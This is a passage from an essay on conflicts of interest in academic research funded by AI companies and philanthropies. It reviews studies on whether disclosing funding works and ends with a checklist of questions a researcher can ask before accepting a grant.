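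All these rules rely on authors to report their own ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues' count of social media research suggests that many do not. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, an American law of 2010, instead requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the payments in a public, searchable database. O'Connor and Callender mention this registry as something medicine has and philosophy lacks. An equivalent for AI would require OpenAI and Anthropic to list every academic they paid, so that journal editors could quickly check authors' declarations.

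The registry has not stopped the payments, and companies reported more than $12 billion for 2023. This doesn't count against the registry if its purpose is to inform people, but disclosure can't be relied on to make academics turn down AI companies' money.

### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could look at the jar up close, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the estimates were accurate and others when the estimates were high. The table gives the advisers' average suggestions, to the nearest dollar.

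| What the adviser earned money for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16 |
| High estimates | No | $20 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24 |

The students who knew that their adviser wanted a high estimate did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the adviser's extra exaggeration. They earned less than students who had been told nothing, and their advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that an adviser may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting she expects, and may also feel that people who believe her after a warning are themselves at fault.

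An academic who discloses a grant from Anthropic has a reputation to lose, and her referees and readers can check her reasoning, whereas the students met once and nobody would ever know who had exaggerated. The effect would be most likely in a paper's conclusion, where a researcher has most freedom. Lundh and colleagues found a mismatch between conclusions and results in sponsored drug trials. Nobody has shown that disclosure contributed to this, but editors could guard against it by asking a referee to compare the conclusion with the results whenever a paper discloses a financial tie.

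Disclosing a study's funder can also lead readers to distrust rigorous and weak studies equally, which does not help them tell the two apart. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funder. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial, and they discounted the rigorous trials as heavily as the weak ones.

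John, Loewenstein and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019 that when a medical journal randomly let some of its referees see authors' conflicts of interest, those referees rated papers about the same as the others did. This suggests that referees who know about a conflict make little use of the information, so philosophy journals that hide funding from referees to protect anonymity may lose little by doing so.

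The effect of a disclosure seems to depend as much on who reads it as on what it says. Barrios and colleagues, whose results ProMarket discusses, showed economists and members of the American public descriptions of papers with possible conflicts of interest. Economists discounted papers in their own speciality less than other economists did, and the public discounted them most. The researchers think this is because people find it hard to believe that a colleague is biased. Giorgio Monti, a competition lawyer, offers other explanations, including that specialists may know the author's record or trust the journal's referees. His colleague Magali Eben says she is more suspicious of papers in her own field, because she knows who has funding that a paper does not mention.

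These results bear indirectly on Victor Kumar's worry that a disclosure only affects readers who already distrust the funder, since none of the experiments compared an unpopular company with a popular foundation. They do suggest that a disclosure has less effect on readers who are close to the author. The philosophy of AI is a small field where the same funders support many of the specialists, so a note about Good Ventures might matter least to the people best able to judge the paper, and would probably matter more to a legislator's adviser.

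Monti thinks "the safeguards need to be richer than just disclosure". He points to the Netherlands, where academics must publish their findings even if the funder dislikes them, and suggests that readers might stop discounting funded work if they trusted such protections. His suggestion is plausible and would be easy to test by stating in some of the descriptions that the funder had no right to see or delay the results.

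### Questions to ask before accepting

A researcher offered funding by an AI company or a philanthropy can request a written agreement and ask the funder, her university and herself these questions.

- Can anyone stop or delay publication, and for how long? Betty Dong lost two years because she needed the company's consent. A fixed limit of a month or two for removing trade secrets is normal.
- May I name the funder now, to everyone who works with me? Epoch could not, and its contributors found out after they had written the problems.
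- Who will own the data, and what may the funder do with it? If the answer includes a promise, such as not to train a model on the material, it should be in the contract.
- Who chose this project, and did they also choose the subject? An independent committee answers only half of this question. The Alignment Project's reviewers are independent of OpenAI, but they can only pick projects on alignment.
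- Where does an intermediary get its money, and could its management change during my grant? The AI Safety Fund passed from an outside non-profit to the companies' own forum within two years.
- What could the funder withdraw apart from the grant? METR takes no company's money and would still be in difficulty if the companies closed their models to it.
- How much of my income, or my group's, would come from this funder? At the Health Effects Institute neither side paid for everything. A postdoc whose whole salary comes from one grant has no such protection and might ask whether the university would cover a gap.
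- Does any payment depend on the result, or on the funder giving me more work afterwards? Apollo Research rules out the first. The second is harder to exclude, and a single longer grant is safer than a series of short ones.
- Would I still apply if the university published my proposal and its reasons for approving it? For several years, nobody at the University of California asked a tobacco company for money on those terms.
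- What will the funder say about me? BP's advisers valued Princeton's name as proof of the company's good intentions. A researcher can ask to approve any announcement that mentions her, and can refuse to appear in one.
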